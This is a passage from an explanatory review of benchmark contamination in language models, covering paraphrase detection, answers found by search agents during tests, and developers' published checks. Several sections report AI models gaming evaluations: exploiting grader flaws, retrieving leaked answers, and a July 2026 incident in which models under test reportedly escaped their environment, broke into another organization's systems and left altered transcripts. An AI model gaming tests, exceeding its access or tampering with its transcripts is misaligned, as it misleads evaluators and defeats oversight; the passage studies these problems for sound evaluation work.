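Balloccu and colleagues argue that benchmark items users enter into a model are hard to find because users surround them with instructions, cut them short or alter them to see if the model can still answer. Shortening or rewording an item can defeat an n-gram search, but added instructions alone should not, because the item's own words are still there.

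Most users do not include the answers, so it is less clear how much these items help a model. Balloccu and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on test-like text with instructions improved performance even without answers. But in the translation experiment by Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues, source sentences without their translations made little difference. The risk is greatest when users send the answers too. Researchers did this in several of the papers, either by showing the model solved examples or by asking it to grade a response against the correct answer.

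Before training on conversations, a developer can search them for test items, and it can keep a record of which conversations it used. Researchers can avoid the problem by running benchmarks only through services whose terms rule out training on users' data.

### Paraphrases and translations

Yang and colleagues showed in 2023 that rewording easily defeats a text search. They had a language model rewrite test items until an n-gram check no longer matched them. In one GSM8K problem, ducks that "lay 16 eggs per day" became ducks that "produce 16 eggs each day", and the numbers stayed the same. After training on the rewritten tests, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model went from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K. A related programming model of the same size went from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, where GPT-4 scored 67.0%. Translating MMLU questions into Chinese also got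 them past the n-gram check, and training on the translations raised scores almost as much.

These models were trained on little besides the rewritten test, with 16 passes through it for MMLU. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what a text search can overlook, but much weaker evidence of how far ordinary training data inflates scores.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* reports a search for reworded benchmark items in all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. The search used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, to find the training examples closest to each test item. A language model then judged whether each pair was a semantic duplicate. Every item in MBPP had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the items from CodeForces, a set of programming contest problems. The researchers also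 tested published filters on the duplicates, including those for GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

The coverage figures depend on a broad definition of a duplicate, which includes any training example that sets the same task, sets a more general task that includes it, or supplies the key idea. MBPP consists of simple exercises, so a large collection of code would probably contain most of them. The judging model also accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that people had labeled as non-duplicates. With as many as 100 candidates per item from each of five data sets, such errors could add up, although a second, stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs. The figures could also be too low, because the researchers searched only a small part of the pretraining data and the judging model missed many partial duplicates.

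Semantic duplicates also undermine the comparison between flagged and clean items. The researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the murder mysteries in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Its accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on that half, and by just as much on the half for which it had seen no duplicates. Comparing the two halves would therefore have given an estimated inflation of about zero, even if an internal check had flagged the first half perfectly.

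Training on examples that were similar to the test items but not duplicates did not produce these gains. The effect also varied between benchmarks, and training on reworded ZebraLogic puzzles hardly helped.

The researchers then tried a lower rate of four duplicates of each item per 10,000 training examples, which was their estimate of the natural rate. In all three models they tested, accuracy on the unseen half was still 10 to 11 points higher than after clean training. However, they had based the estimate on MBPP, and they found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo data. They also duplicated 125 items at once, so duplicates made up 5% of the training examples. Accuracy would probably rise less on a benchmark with less common tasks.

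Developers can catch many reworded items with the same combination of embeddings and a judging model. When Yang and colleagues tested the combination on pairs of MMLU questions, it detected nearly all the paraphrases and Chinese translations, while 10-word matching detected none. Embeddings alone worked less well, because a similarity threshold that suited one subject produced many errors in another. Computing embeddings for about 260 gigabytes of Olmo text took two days on eight high-end GPUs, so a developer might search all of its post-training data but only a sample of its other training data.

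### When similar material is ordinary learning

A developer could defend semantic duplicates by pointing out that a programmer who has written hundreds of small functions will find the next one easy, and that this is not cheating. People use models mostly for common tasks, so it makes sense to train on many examples of them, and a test of common tasks will inevitably resemble the training data. The Olmo study accepts this objection as valid but argues that developers should then say openly that the test is no longer separate from the training data, and that skill on familiar kinds of problems may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

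Under Angulo and colleagues' definition of contamination, either side can be right, depending on what the score is meant to show. Practice on similar functions is fair preparation if MBPP measures whether a model can write routine Python functions, but it makes the score misleading if a developer cites that score as evidence that the model can reason through new problems.

The experiments on Olmo 3 fit both descriptions. Training on duplicates of MBPP items also raised the score on HumanEval, a different programming benchmark, from 55% to 67%, which looks like ordinary learning. Training on duplicates of MuSR mysteries did not improve the score on a separate set of detective puzzles, which looks more like learning one test's format. But the model scored close to chance on those puzzles before and after training, so they were a poor test of whether the skill carried over.

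Yang and colleagues found a GSM8K test problem about the ages of family members that matched a problem in the benchmark's own training set except for the names and numbers. They left open whether such pairs count as contamination. To find out how much the pattern matters, evaluators can change the names and numbers, or add an irrelevant clause, and test the model again. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing the changes before scoring and publishing both results. A large drop in score is evidence that the model relied on the familiar pattern, though they caution that it is not proof.

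### Source documents and later outcomes

A test can be compromised before anyone outside its team has seen it. Suppose researchers write private questions about genetic diseases from published case reports. A model that trained on those reports may recall the diagnosis without working it out from the symptoms. Because the researchers wrote the questions in their own words, a search for the questions would find little or nothing. The researchers could instead give the developer a list of source documents to search for. They could also write questions that require evidence from several documents, so that recalling one isn't enough.

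Other questions require a model to predict something that has since happened. Angulo and colleagues give the example of asking which gene causes a disease, using only evidence available before the link was discovered. If the training data extends past the discovery, the model can reproduce the result instead of predicting it. A search of the training data may miss this, because the question may be new and share no text with it. The remedy is to compare the date of each outcome with the date when the training data ends, but outsiders rely on the developer to tell them when the data ends.

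Researchers have often treated a drop in scores on questions from after a model's training cutoff as a sign that the earlier questions had leaked. Zhang, Dev and colleagues found in *Test of Time* that this signal depends heavily on how the questions are made. Scores on questions written by a language model could follow a very different pattern over time from scores on fill-in-the-blank questions taken from the same material. Steady scores are therefore weak evidence that a benchmark is uncontaminated.

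A model with web access can also find the outcome during the test. Evaluators sometimes try to prevent this by limiting search results to pages from before the event. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* that search engines' date filters are not reliable enough for this, and recommended stronger safeguards or saved copies of the web with fixed dates.

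### Answers found during the test

*Run-time contamination*, which Angulo and colleagues call acquired contamination, happens when a model finds answers while taking the test. The answers may be on a public web page or in a file that the evaluators left in the test environment by mistake. This leaves no trace in the training data, and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, points out that it can affect a benchmark newer than the model. A benchmark's developers cannot rule it out in advance for everyone who uses the benchmark, because it depends on what a particular model could reach and what it did.

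Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched the logs of CAISI's past tests for such cases. They distinguish "solution contamination", in which a model obtains information that reveals the solution, from "grader gaming", in which it raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the automatic scoring, without any leak. Solution contamination produced successful answers in 0.3% of the logs for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and in 0.1% of those for SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs. These figures are lower bounds and come from models released by 2025. On Cybench, only the two most capable OpenAI models had succeeded this way.

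Research agents, which search the web and read many pages before answering, have more chances to find a benchmark's answers. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested three Perplexity agents. For about 3% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the benchmark with its answers. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, which hosted the copies, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. This lowers the score on the whole benchmark by about half a point at most. However, the figure covers only one website, and small differences can change the ranking on a benchmark this hard.

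Blocking the site gave better evidence of the leak's effect than comparing groups of questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the agents did no better on questions they had found copies of than on the others. But when the researchers blocked the site, one agent became less accurate on the questions it had found copies of. Those questions were apparently harder than the others, which had hidden the benefit of finding a copy.

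Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied six medical benchmarks and distinguished three levels of leak. In the mildest, the search results point to sites likely to host the benchmark; in the next, the agent retrieves the question or its source text; and in the most serious, it retrieves the question with its answer. Most of their tests used Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent whose every step they could inspect. The agent found explicit answers for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older benchmark based on Indian medical entrance exams. Its accuracy on that benchmark rose from 19% just before it found an answer to 79% just after, although the 19% figure counts the agent as wrong at every step where it had not yet committed to an answer. Finding only the question or its context did not consistently raise accuracy.

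Wang and colleagues report that leaks inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8% on all 149 and 20.8% on those where its search results had not pointed to a suspicious site. It found an explicit answer to only three of the questions, and those three answers could have added at most 2 points. At least some of the gap probably arose because the questions that led to suspicious sites were easier. Comparisons of flagged and clean items in training data have the same weakness.

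Commercial agents differed widely in how often they found leaked answers. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited a page containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaks can have added very little. Another agent, Valyu, had no such leaks on MedQA, possibly because it searches curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers. But its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed papers.

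Evaluators can prevent most run-time contamination by cutting off the internet or by giving every agent the same fixed collection of documents. But a test of web research needs a wider range of sources, and blocking one site leaves copies of its content on others, so someone has to read the transcripts. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how language models can first score each transcript against a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark. Outsiders usually cannot do this for commercial research agents, because these return a summary and a list of pages but not the full record of the search.

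Isolating models during testing can also fail. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into another organization's systems. Angulo and colleagues note that accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key, and that investigators found altered transcripts. The test deliberately used relaxed safety settings, so the incident is weak evidence of how often this might happen. But when a model can tamper with its own transcript, evaluators also need to monitor the test environment from outside.

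## What developers have published about their own checks

In 2023, Li and colleagues complained that developers' internal checks were often opaque and incomplete. They said that OpenAI had searched GPT-4's pretraining data for test items but not its fine-tuning data, and that Meta had published contamination figures for only two of the more than 20 benchmarks on which it tested Llama 2. They also said that developers generally shared too little code and too few details about their training data for others to repeat the analysis. The companies' own documents support most of these claims, although some of the gaps matter less than Li and colleagues suggested.

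### What OpenAI and Meta left out

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI argues that the post-training data was unlikely to contain any particular benchmark question because it was far smaller than the pretraining data, but acknowledges that "we did not check explicitly."

The omission could have affected only some of GPT-4's scores. OpenAI ran the standard benchmarks, such as MMLU, on the model before post-training, so a leak in the post-training data cannot have raised those scores. It ran the exams on the finished model. On the multiple-choice exams, the finished model averaged 74.0% and the earlier version 73.7%, which makes a widespread leak unlikely. Scores on single exams changed much more, in both directions. On the Advanced Placement exams, post-training raised the chemistry score from 58% to 72% and lowered the calculus score from 67% to 58%. A leak could therefore have affected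 one or two exams without noticeably changing the average.

The figures for standard benchmarks have larger gaps. OpenAI estimated the share of exposed items for six benchmarks, from about 0.6% for MMLU to 25% for HumanEval. Except for HumanEval, each estimate came from 1,000 randomly chosen items. OpenAI reported scores without the flagged items only for HumanEval and DROP. Li and colleagues overlooked these figures and describe OpenAI as having used exams instead of standard benchmarks.

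If OpenAI's estimate that 0.6% of MMLU items were contaminated is right, the missing score is unimportant, because removing so few items can hardly change the result. But according to Li and colleagues, Meta found that about 11% of MMLU items had more than 80% of their tokens in Llama 2's training data. OpenAI's figure may be lower because its rule missed copies or because its training data contained fewer of them, and the published figures are not enough to tell which.

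The exam results are more complete. For 34 exams and coding tests, OpenAI listed the share of flagged questions and, where it could, the score with and without them. It used the lower score as its headline result, which lowered GPT-4's SAT Math score from 710 to 700. For the GRE writing test and two AP English exams, the check flagged between 79% and 100% of the questions. OpenAI gave no score without the flagged questions for these exams, so this precaution had no effect on their results.

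OpenAI published the underlying percentages, so readers can also check its arithmetic. One column does not match its description. OpenAI defines "degradation" as the score on clean questions minus the score on flagged ones. For the LSAT that would be 19.5 points, but the table gives 10%, which is the relative change from the overall score to the clean score. A reader who relied on the definition would think the gap was about half its real size.

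OpenAI also volunteered two facts that outsiders could hardly have established. Parts of BIG-bench had entered the training data by accident, so the company left that benchmark out of its results. OpenAI had also deliberately added some problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets to the pretraining data. It advised readers to treat the GSM8K score as falling between a score on an unfamiliar task and a score after training for that benchmark.

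Meta may have left out most of its benchmarks because it checked them and found no effect above its cut-off of about two standard errors. Readers would still want the numbers, because on a benchmark with 164 items, such as HumanEval, one standard error can be almost 4 points. An inflation of 6 or 7 points could therefore fall below the cut-off and go unreported.

The complaint that outsiders cannot replicate these checks is partly right. Li and colleagues found Meta's implementation unclear, but *Llama 2* does give the length of the matching runs, the permitted gaps and the cut-offs. Outsiders could program OpenAI's rule from its description, but they lack the text to run it on because OpenAI declined to describe how it had built its data set. OpenAI also gave no list of flagged questions, so nobody else could judge whether the matches were real.

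### GPT-4 and the Codeforces problems

Zhang and colleagues use GPT-4's results on the programming-contest site Codeforces to show what can go wrong when developers disclose too little. In their account, OpenAI reported state-of-the-art performance on a set of Codeforces problems and claimed no contamination. Someone then showed that GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 problems from before 2021 but none of the more recent ones. They cite a Twitter post for this test.

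The *GPT-4 Technical Report* reports 0% contamination on Codeforces and gives GPT-4 a rating of 392, which is below the fifth percentile of human competitors. OpenAI tested the model on 10 recent contests of about six problems each, with 10 attempts per problem. The model solved nothing in about half of the simulated contests.

The Twitter test and OpenAI's own result both found that GPT-4 was very poor at recent problems. Its perfect score on old ones strongly suggests memorisation, although the sample was only 10 problems and the older ones may have been easier. OpenAI's rating came from recent contests, and its 0% contamination figure may well have been correct for those. The case is better evidence that a contamination figure can mislead because it applies only to the items the developer checked. Anyone who had tried GPT-4 on older Codeforces problems would have greatly overestimated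 its ability.

Zhang and colleagues also cite Anthropic's claim of a "zero to one" moment in Capture the Flag tasks, hacking exercises in which the goal is to find a hidden string. The research organization Transluce later found that Claude 3.5 had "solved" some broken tasks by producing memorised answers. This is strong evidence of contamination, because a model cannot solve a broken task legitimately. Zhang and colleagues argue that overlap statistics would have shown that overlap contributed significantly to the claimed breakthroughs. Such statistics would have shown exposure, but not how much it raised the scores, as the earlier experiments showed.

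Other disputes remain unresolved because outsiders have so little evidence. Critics accused OpenAI of cheating with its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, and OpenAI denied it.

### Nine models out of thirty

Zhang and colleagues examined how common disclosure was among 30 developers, using each developer's main model and benchmark results published before September 2024. They searched each developer's papers, technical reports and websites for terms such as "contamination" and "overlap", and scored the model 1 or 0.

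A model scored 1 if its training data was public, since anyone could then measure the overlap, or if its developer had published overlap figures for public benchmarks on which it reported results. The figures had to be detailed enough to be meaningful, and the developer had to describe the method clearly. Filtering the test items out before training also counted, since this implied zero overlap.

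Nine of the 30 models scored 1. Four of them (Pythia, OLMo, RedPajama-INCITE and StarCoder 2) had public training data, and the developers of the other five had published an analysis. The remaining 21 models scored 0 in the paper's table, although its text gives their number as 23. For 20 of these, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2 and DeepSeek's model, the researchers found no published analysis. Google had published some analysis for Gemini 1.5 Pro but did not describe its method in enough detail.

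Three of the nine developers qualified only after the researchers wrote to them. Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, ran a script the researchers supplied. Alibaba added an analysis to its Qwen2 report, and Apple specified which benchmarks it had filtered out of its training data. Ordinary practice was therefore worse than the total of nine implies, though some companies were willing to disclose more when asked.

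The standard was also low, because Zhang and colleagues chose not to judge the quality of the methods and a developer could pass without covering all its benchmarks. The coverage they recorded for the five published analyses varied widely, and the figures for GPT-4 leave out the exams.

| Model | Benchmarks with published results | Benchmarks covered | Data covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 8 | 6 | Pretraining |
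| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | Not counted | 15 | Pretraining |
| Qwen2 (Alibaba) | 14 | 8 | Pretraining and post-training |
| Palmyra X V3 (Writer) | 9 | 27, including all 9 | Pretraining and fine-tuning |
| Apple Intelligence (Apple) | 24 | 12, by filtering | Training data, stage not specified |

Writer's analysis is the easiest to interpret because the script is public and other developers could run it. The analysis found some overlap in 13 of the 27 benchmarks. Several of these, such as CNN/Daily Mail and WikiFact, take their text from news sites or Wikipedia, so the overlap might not include any answers.

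Alibaba removed a text from Qwen2's training data if it shared at least 13 tokens with a test item, in the same order but possibly with gaps, and those tokens made up at least 60% of the shorter of the two. To measure the remaining contamination, Alibaba set aside every test item that shared an unbroken run of 13 tokens with the training data and calculated the score on the rest. Outsiders can program both rules, but they can't repeat the checks because they can't obtain the training data.

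Meta's method for Llama 3.1 is harder to transfer to another model. Meta measured the share of each item's tokens that lay in 8-token runs also found in the pretraining data. For each benchmark, it then chose the threshold for counting an item as contaminated that gave the largest significant estimate of score inflation across three model sizes. This follows the approach of *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* and is less likely to hide an effect than a fixed threshold. But an outsider would need the model's result on every item to repeat the choice, and because the thresholds differ, the share of contaminated items can't be compared across benchmarks.

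Apple deleted documents that shared a run of 4 to 13 tokens with a test item, unless the run was common enough to pass a threshold of 1,000. This filtering implies zero overlap only for matches of this kind, so paraphrased test items could remain in the data. Apple also had not filtered for half of the benchmarks on which it reported results.

Outsiders can repeat the whole search, choose a different matching rule and inspect the matches only for the four models with public training data. None of these models came from the companies that sold the leading models at the time.

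### A stricter audit in 2026

Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders check system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports for controls against each of the five types of contamination. For the first capability score in each document's main text, the coders recorded whether the document fully described each control, only mentioned it or left it out.

Two of the 38 documents in the final analysis (5%) fully described their controls for direct contamination, and 21% at least mentioned them. No document fully described a control for derivative contamination, in which the model has trained on an item's source. For outcomes published later, 8% fully described a control, and another 8% did for familiar patterns. In 21 of the documents, the model had some way to find answers during the test, and one of these fully described how the evaluators had prevented or detected this. No document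 addressed all five types.

These percentages are rough because the coders often disagreed. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the audit's eight questions. When one coder recoded some of the documents, kappa between the two rounds was 0.84. A team member who had coded nothing then settled 98 disputed entries out of 280.

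Kappa understates how reliable the coding was. When almost every document omits something, two coders will agree most of the time by chance, so kappa can be near zero even when they agree often. For derivative contamination, the coders agreed on 79% of the documents, but kappa was 0.00. For direct contamination, they agreed on 69%, and a measure less sensitive to rare answers gave 0.68, above the 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance as acceptable. The true share of full descriptions may not be exactly 5%, but the coders would have to have made a great many errors for disclosure to be good.

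The audit is less informative about developers. About half of the documents came from seven organizations that release models or evaluations. The rest were research papers, whose authors usually cannot search a commercial model's training data. The coders also assessed only the first score in each document, even when a later one was better documented, so a developer could check one benchmark carefully for contamination and still receive a low mark.

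System cards disclosed less than the other two kinds of document. Angulo and colleagues attribute this to lack of space, since one card may cover dozens of evaluations.

### OpenAI stops using SWE-bench Verified

The most detailed recent disclosures concern SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. A model is given the report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and must write a fix that passes tests it is not shown. OpenAI produced this version in 2024 by having engineers remove unfair tasks from a larger set, and developers were soon routinely quoting scores on it.

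OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to stop too. It gave two reasons, faulty tests and contamination, and the faulty tests make the contamination more serious.

OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Some tests accepted only fixes that used a particular function name, which the bug report never mentioned. Others checked whether the model had fixed additional bugs that the report did not describe. A model that has memorized the original fix can meet these hidden requirements without having to guess them.

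If no model could pass those 82 tasks without such knowledge, a model that lacked it could score at most about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the preceding six months.

OpenAI first noticed contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. One task, based on a bug report for Django, required a parameter called "edit_only" that the report did not explicitly request. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django might have added the parameter around version 4.1, which was correct.

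The company then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had each task's description, original repair and tests, and 15 turns to draw out details. One model judged how much each reply revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models that GPT-5 questioned reproduced specific details of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the bug report and the repair, including the line numbers, from a task's identification number alone.

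These examples leave little doubt that all three models had trained on some of the tasks or their solutions, but they do not show how many. OpenAI published no rate for any model. It reports evidence that models do better on problems they have seen, but not how much better. For GPT-5.2, it could have checked more directly by searching its own training data for the 500 repairs, but the announcement includes no count from such a search.

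An outsider could build a similar probe, because the tasks and repairs are public, OpenAI published sample prompts, and the three models were commercially available. But nobody could confirm OpenAI's labels without the full instructions for the judging models and the results for each task. OpenAI recommended the public part of SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, although OpenAI's probe found some contamination there. The cases were rarer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete repair from memory.

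### Anthropic's checks on Claude Mythos Preview

Six weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported a score of 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 80.8% for the model's predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had scored 0 in the 2024 survey, but this card devotes five of its more than 240 pages to contamination.

Anthropic removes test material from its training data, but it still saw signs of memorisation in SWE-bench Verified and in two related benchmarks, Multilingual and Pro. In one case, the model worked out and tested a repair of its own, then seemed to recall the original one and reproduced its helper functions exactly. (Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic describes SWE-bench Pro as having no public leakage of the correct solutions.)

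Anthropic had a Claude model compare every attempted repair with the original repair and estimate the probability that the tested model had memorised the original. Copied comments counted as evidence, as did identical code where other solutions were possible. Anthropic told the auditing model to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program also searched for copied comments. If either method flagged an attempt by any model in the comparison, Anthropic marked the task as potentially memorised.

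Anthropic recalculated the scores at every possible filter threshold, and Mythos Preview stayed well ahead at all of them. At a probability threshold of 0.7, the filter removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark, and Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. As Anthropic put flagged tasks back in, the older models' scores fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. The company acknowledges that this is consistent with the model having memorised some of the harder tasks.

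Anthropic concludes that memorisation does not explain the improvement, and the evidence is good for the comparison between its own models. Reporting results at all thresholds prevents a developer from picking a convenient one. But the method checks for copied text, so if a model had memorised only what the hidden tests require and generated the rest of the repair, the auditing model might find little evidence of memorisation.

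OpenAI's review gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, failing about 30 of the 500 tasks on average, so it must have passed at least 50 of the roughly 82 that OpenAI's engineers considered faulty. It may have memorized the requirements or inferred them from the style of the surrounding code, or the engineers may have been too strict. Neither company published its results for each task, so outsiders cannot check how often the tasks OpenAI considered faulty were also ones that Anthropic flagged. Anthropic also points to similar gains on internal benchmarks that are absent from any training data, but outsiders cannot examine those either.

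Anthropic searched its full pretraining data for CharXiv Reasoning, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers. It had filtered out the test images by comparing perceptual hashes, which are digital fingerprints of pictures, but it still found most of the questions and answers as text. Few developers have disclosed this much overlap on a benchmark for which they still report a score.

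Anthropic then rewrote 100 of the items by hand so that the correct answer changed, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. A model that recited memorised answers would get these wrong. Mythos Preview, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the rewritten questions than on the originals, which is good evidence against a large effect from memorisation. But because all three improved, the new questions were probably a little easier, which could hide a small effect. A difference of a few points would also be hard to detect with only 100 questions.

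Anthropic could not do the same for MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions with images. Many of the images appeared in the training data through textbooks and homework-help sites, and few of the questions were suitable for rewriting. The company left the benchmark out of the card, which was more careful than publishing a score it couldn't interpret. However, Anthropic did not say what share of the images it had found in the training data.

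The five pages cover only four of the 12 benchmarks in the card's summary of results. Anthropic chose cases where it thought contamination was a particular concern, and it refers readers to the Claude Opus 4.5 card for its general filtering method. The pages give no overlap figure for GPQA Diamond, for instance, on which the model scored 94.5%. Meta's figures for Llama 2 also covered only some of the benchmarks it reported.

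Outsiders can reproduce little of the analysis. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners because of its hacking ability, so most researchers could not collect its answers and repeat the memorisation test. The card describes the auditing model's task without giving its full instructions, and it includes only examples of the 100 rewritten CharXiv questions. Publishing all 100 would at least have let other researchers repeat the test on the Google and OpenAI models.

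## Contamination reports made without the training data

Researchers who can't see a developer's training data can instead search public text that the developer probably used. They usually search Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. According to Li and colleagues, Common Crawl made up more than 80% of the training data for GPT-3 and the first Llama models. In 2023 they used it to write a contamination report on 15 open models and six multiple-choice benchmarks.

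### From a test question to a web page

Li and colleagues first chose a search window for each model, covering the years its training data probably came from. For the Llama models, they used 2017 to 2020. Mistral had published no dates for its 7B model, so Li and colleagues searched from January 2017 until the model's release in October 2023.

They then turned each test item into a search query by joining the question to its correct answer. For example, the MMLU question about Anderson's ACT theory ends in a blank, so they filled in the correct option to make a complete statement. If a question had no blank, they added the answer after it.

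Common Crawl grows by about 20 terabytes a month, too much for the team to search in full, so they sent each query to Microsoft's Bing search engine, limited the results to the window, and checked whether the address of each matching page was in Common Crawl's index. The index lists addresses without the text of the pages, so the check took only 2.5 terabytes of storage.

Li and colleagues matched text using METEOR, a measure of sentence similarity that accepts different forms of the same word, because exact matching had missed too many real copies in their trials. They flagged an item if its METEOR recall score, roughly the share of the query's words that also occur in the page's text, was above 0.75. They lowered the score when the words came in a different order, and compared the query only with stretches of text up to twice its length, because a long page will contain most common words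 somewhere.

Ecosyste.ms' *Contamination Detector for LLMs Evaluation*, a catalogue copy of the project's code page, includes a sample match. An economics question about monetary policy in a deep recession scored 0.90 against a page on CrackAP, an exam-preparation site. The page's title indicates that it includes an answer and an explanation.

Finally, Li and colleagues labelled each flagged item as question-only or question-and-answer exposure, and compared each model's accuracy on the flagged items with its accuracy on the clean ones. The searches cost about $900 in total, at about $15 per 1,000 Bing queries, so most research groups could afford to check a benchmark this way. Bing limited the length of queries, which ruled out reading-comprehension tests with long passages.

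### Exposure on six benchmarks

| Benchmark | Items | Flagged | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande | 1,267 | 14 (1.1%) | 0 | 14 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 20 (1.6%) | 3 | 17 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1,247 (12.4%) | 46 | 1,201 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 336 (28.7%) | 53 | 283 |
| MMLU | 13,987 | 4,077 (29.1%) | 678 | 3,399 |
| C-Eval | 1,346 | 616 (45.8%) | 69 | 547 |

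The differences mostly depend on where the items came from. People wrote the Winogrande sentences from scratch, and almost none had spread. MMLU and C-Eval consist of exam questions, which students and teachers post and discuss online. Many of these questions came from Word and PDF files, which crawlers often skip, but this offered little protection once other people had copied the questions onto ordinary web pages.

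Most flagged items appeared with their answers. However, the queries contained the answers, so Bing was probably more likely to return pages that included them. The table may therefore understate exposure to questions without their answers.

The flagged share also rose between the periods 2017–2020 and 2020–2023, by up to 21 percentage points on the benchmarks made from exams and by 0.3 points or less on CommonsenseQA and Winogrande. Part of the rise may come from the method, because Bing searches the current web and pages that were online in 2018 may have disappeared since. The earlier figures are therefore probably too low. The HellaSwag figures conflict: Li and colleagues give 8.3% both as the share of items they found for 2017–2020 and as the increase since then, although the later total is only 12.4%.

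The matches came from a fairly small number of websites, which suggests that a developer could remove many of them by blocking those sites. But a list of sites goes out of date. MMLU was first released with a list of web pages to exclude from training data. Li and colleagues calculated that excluding those pages would have prevented only 1.5% of the matches they found, while excluding the entire sites that host them would have prevented 21%.

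### Accuracy on the flagged items

The largest gain was on C-Eval, where Yi 6B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, answered 67% of the clean items correctly and 81% of those that Li and colleagues had found together with their answers. Two other models trained on both Chinese and English, Qwen 7B and Baichuan2 7B, gained about 7 and 4 points. Among the models that Li and colleagues count as English, Llama 2 7B gained about 2 points and Mistral 7B lost 1.

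This comparison is more informative than most comparisons of flagged and clean items. If the flagged questions were easier, the English models should have done better on them too, even though a model trained on few Chinese pages would not have seen the answers. Llama 2 7B is a poor control because its 31% on the clean items is not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Mistral 7B scored 47%, so its lack of a gain is better evidence that memorization explains at least part of Yi's 14-point gain.

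The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, made the 7-point gain on HellaSwag. Some other Llama models gained up to 9 points, while Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and Baichuan2 7B did 2 or 3 points worse on the flagged items. Li and colleagues suggest that larger models gain more because they memorize more. The pattern is uneven, though, since Llama 2 13B lost points while the smaller and larger versions gained them.

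MMLU showed little effect overall, but the effect varied widely by subject. The largest Llama 2 model did 13.5 points better on humanities questions found with their answers than on clean ones, and 4 points better on science and mathematics questions. It did 1 point worse on social science and 4 points worse on the remaining subjects. Across all of MMLU, it scored 69% on clean questions and 57% on questions found without their answers, which were probably harder, like GPT-4's flagged LSAT questions. Differences in difficulty may have distorted the other comparisons as well.

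### Li and colleagues' figures beside Meta's

Llama 2 allows a rare test of Li and colleagues' stand-in for the training data, because Meta had searched the real data. Li and colleagues flagged 8.3% of HellaSwag items, and Meta had marked 8.4% as dirty. On MMLU, Li and colleagues flagged 8.7% and Meta 11%. For the largest model, Li and colleagues measured a gain of 7.3 points on HellaSwag items found with their answers, compared with 7.4 points in Meta's analysis. They concluded that the two sets of results "align well".

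The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Meta did not publish a list of the items it flagged, so two sets of about the same size might have few items in common. The search window is also doubtful because it closed about two years before September 2022, the cutoff Meta gives for Llama 2's pretraining data. Since the flagged share of MMLU had reached 29% by late 2023, a search up to that cutoff might well have given a figure above Meta's 11%.

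The accuracy figures have problems too. In an appendix table, Li and colleagues report that the largest Llama 2 model scored 88.5% on clean HellaSwag items and 87.0% on those found with their answers, a loss of 1.5 points instead of the gain of 7. They do not explain the discrepancy. For MMLU's humanities questions, they compare Meta's gain of 9.8 points with their own gain of 8.5, but their figure is for questions found without answers. The gain for questions found with answers was 13.5 points, as given above.

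### From an indexed page to a training set

Li and colleagues call an item "very likely" to have been in a model's pretraining data if its text was on a page in Common Crawl. This assumes that the crawler saved the relevant text, that the developer used that crawl, and that the developer's filters kept the page.

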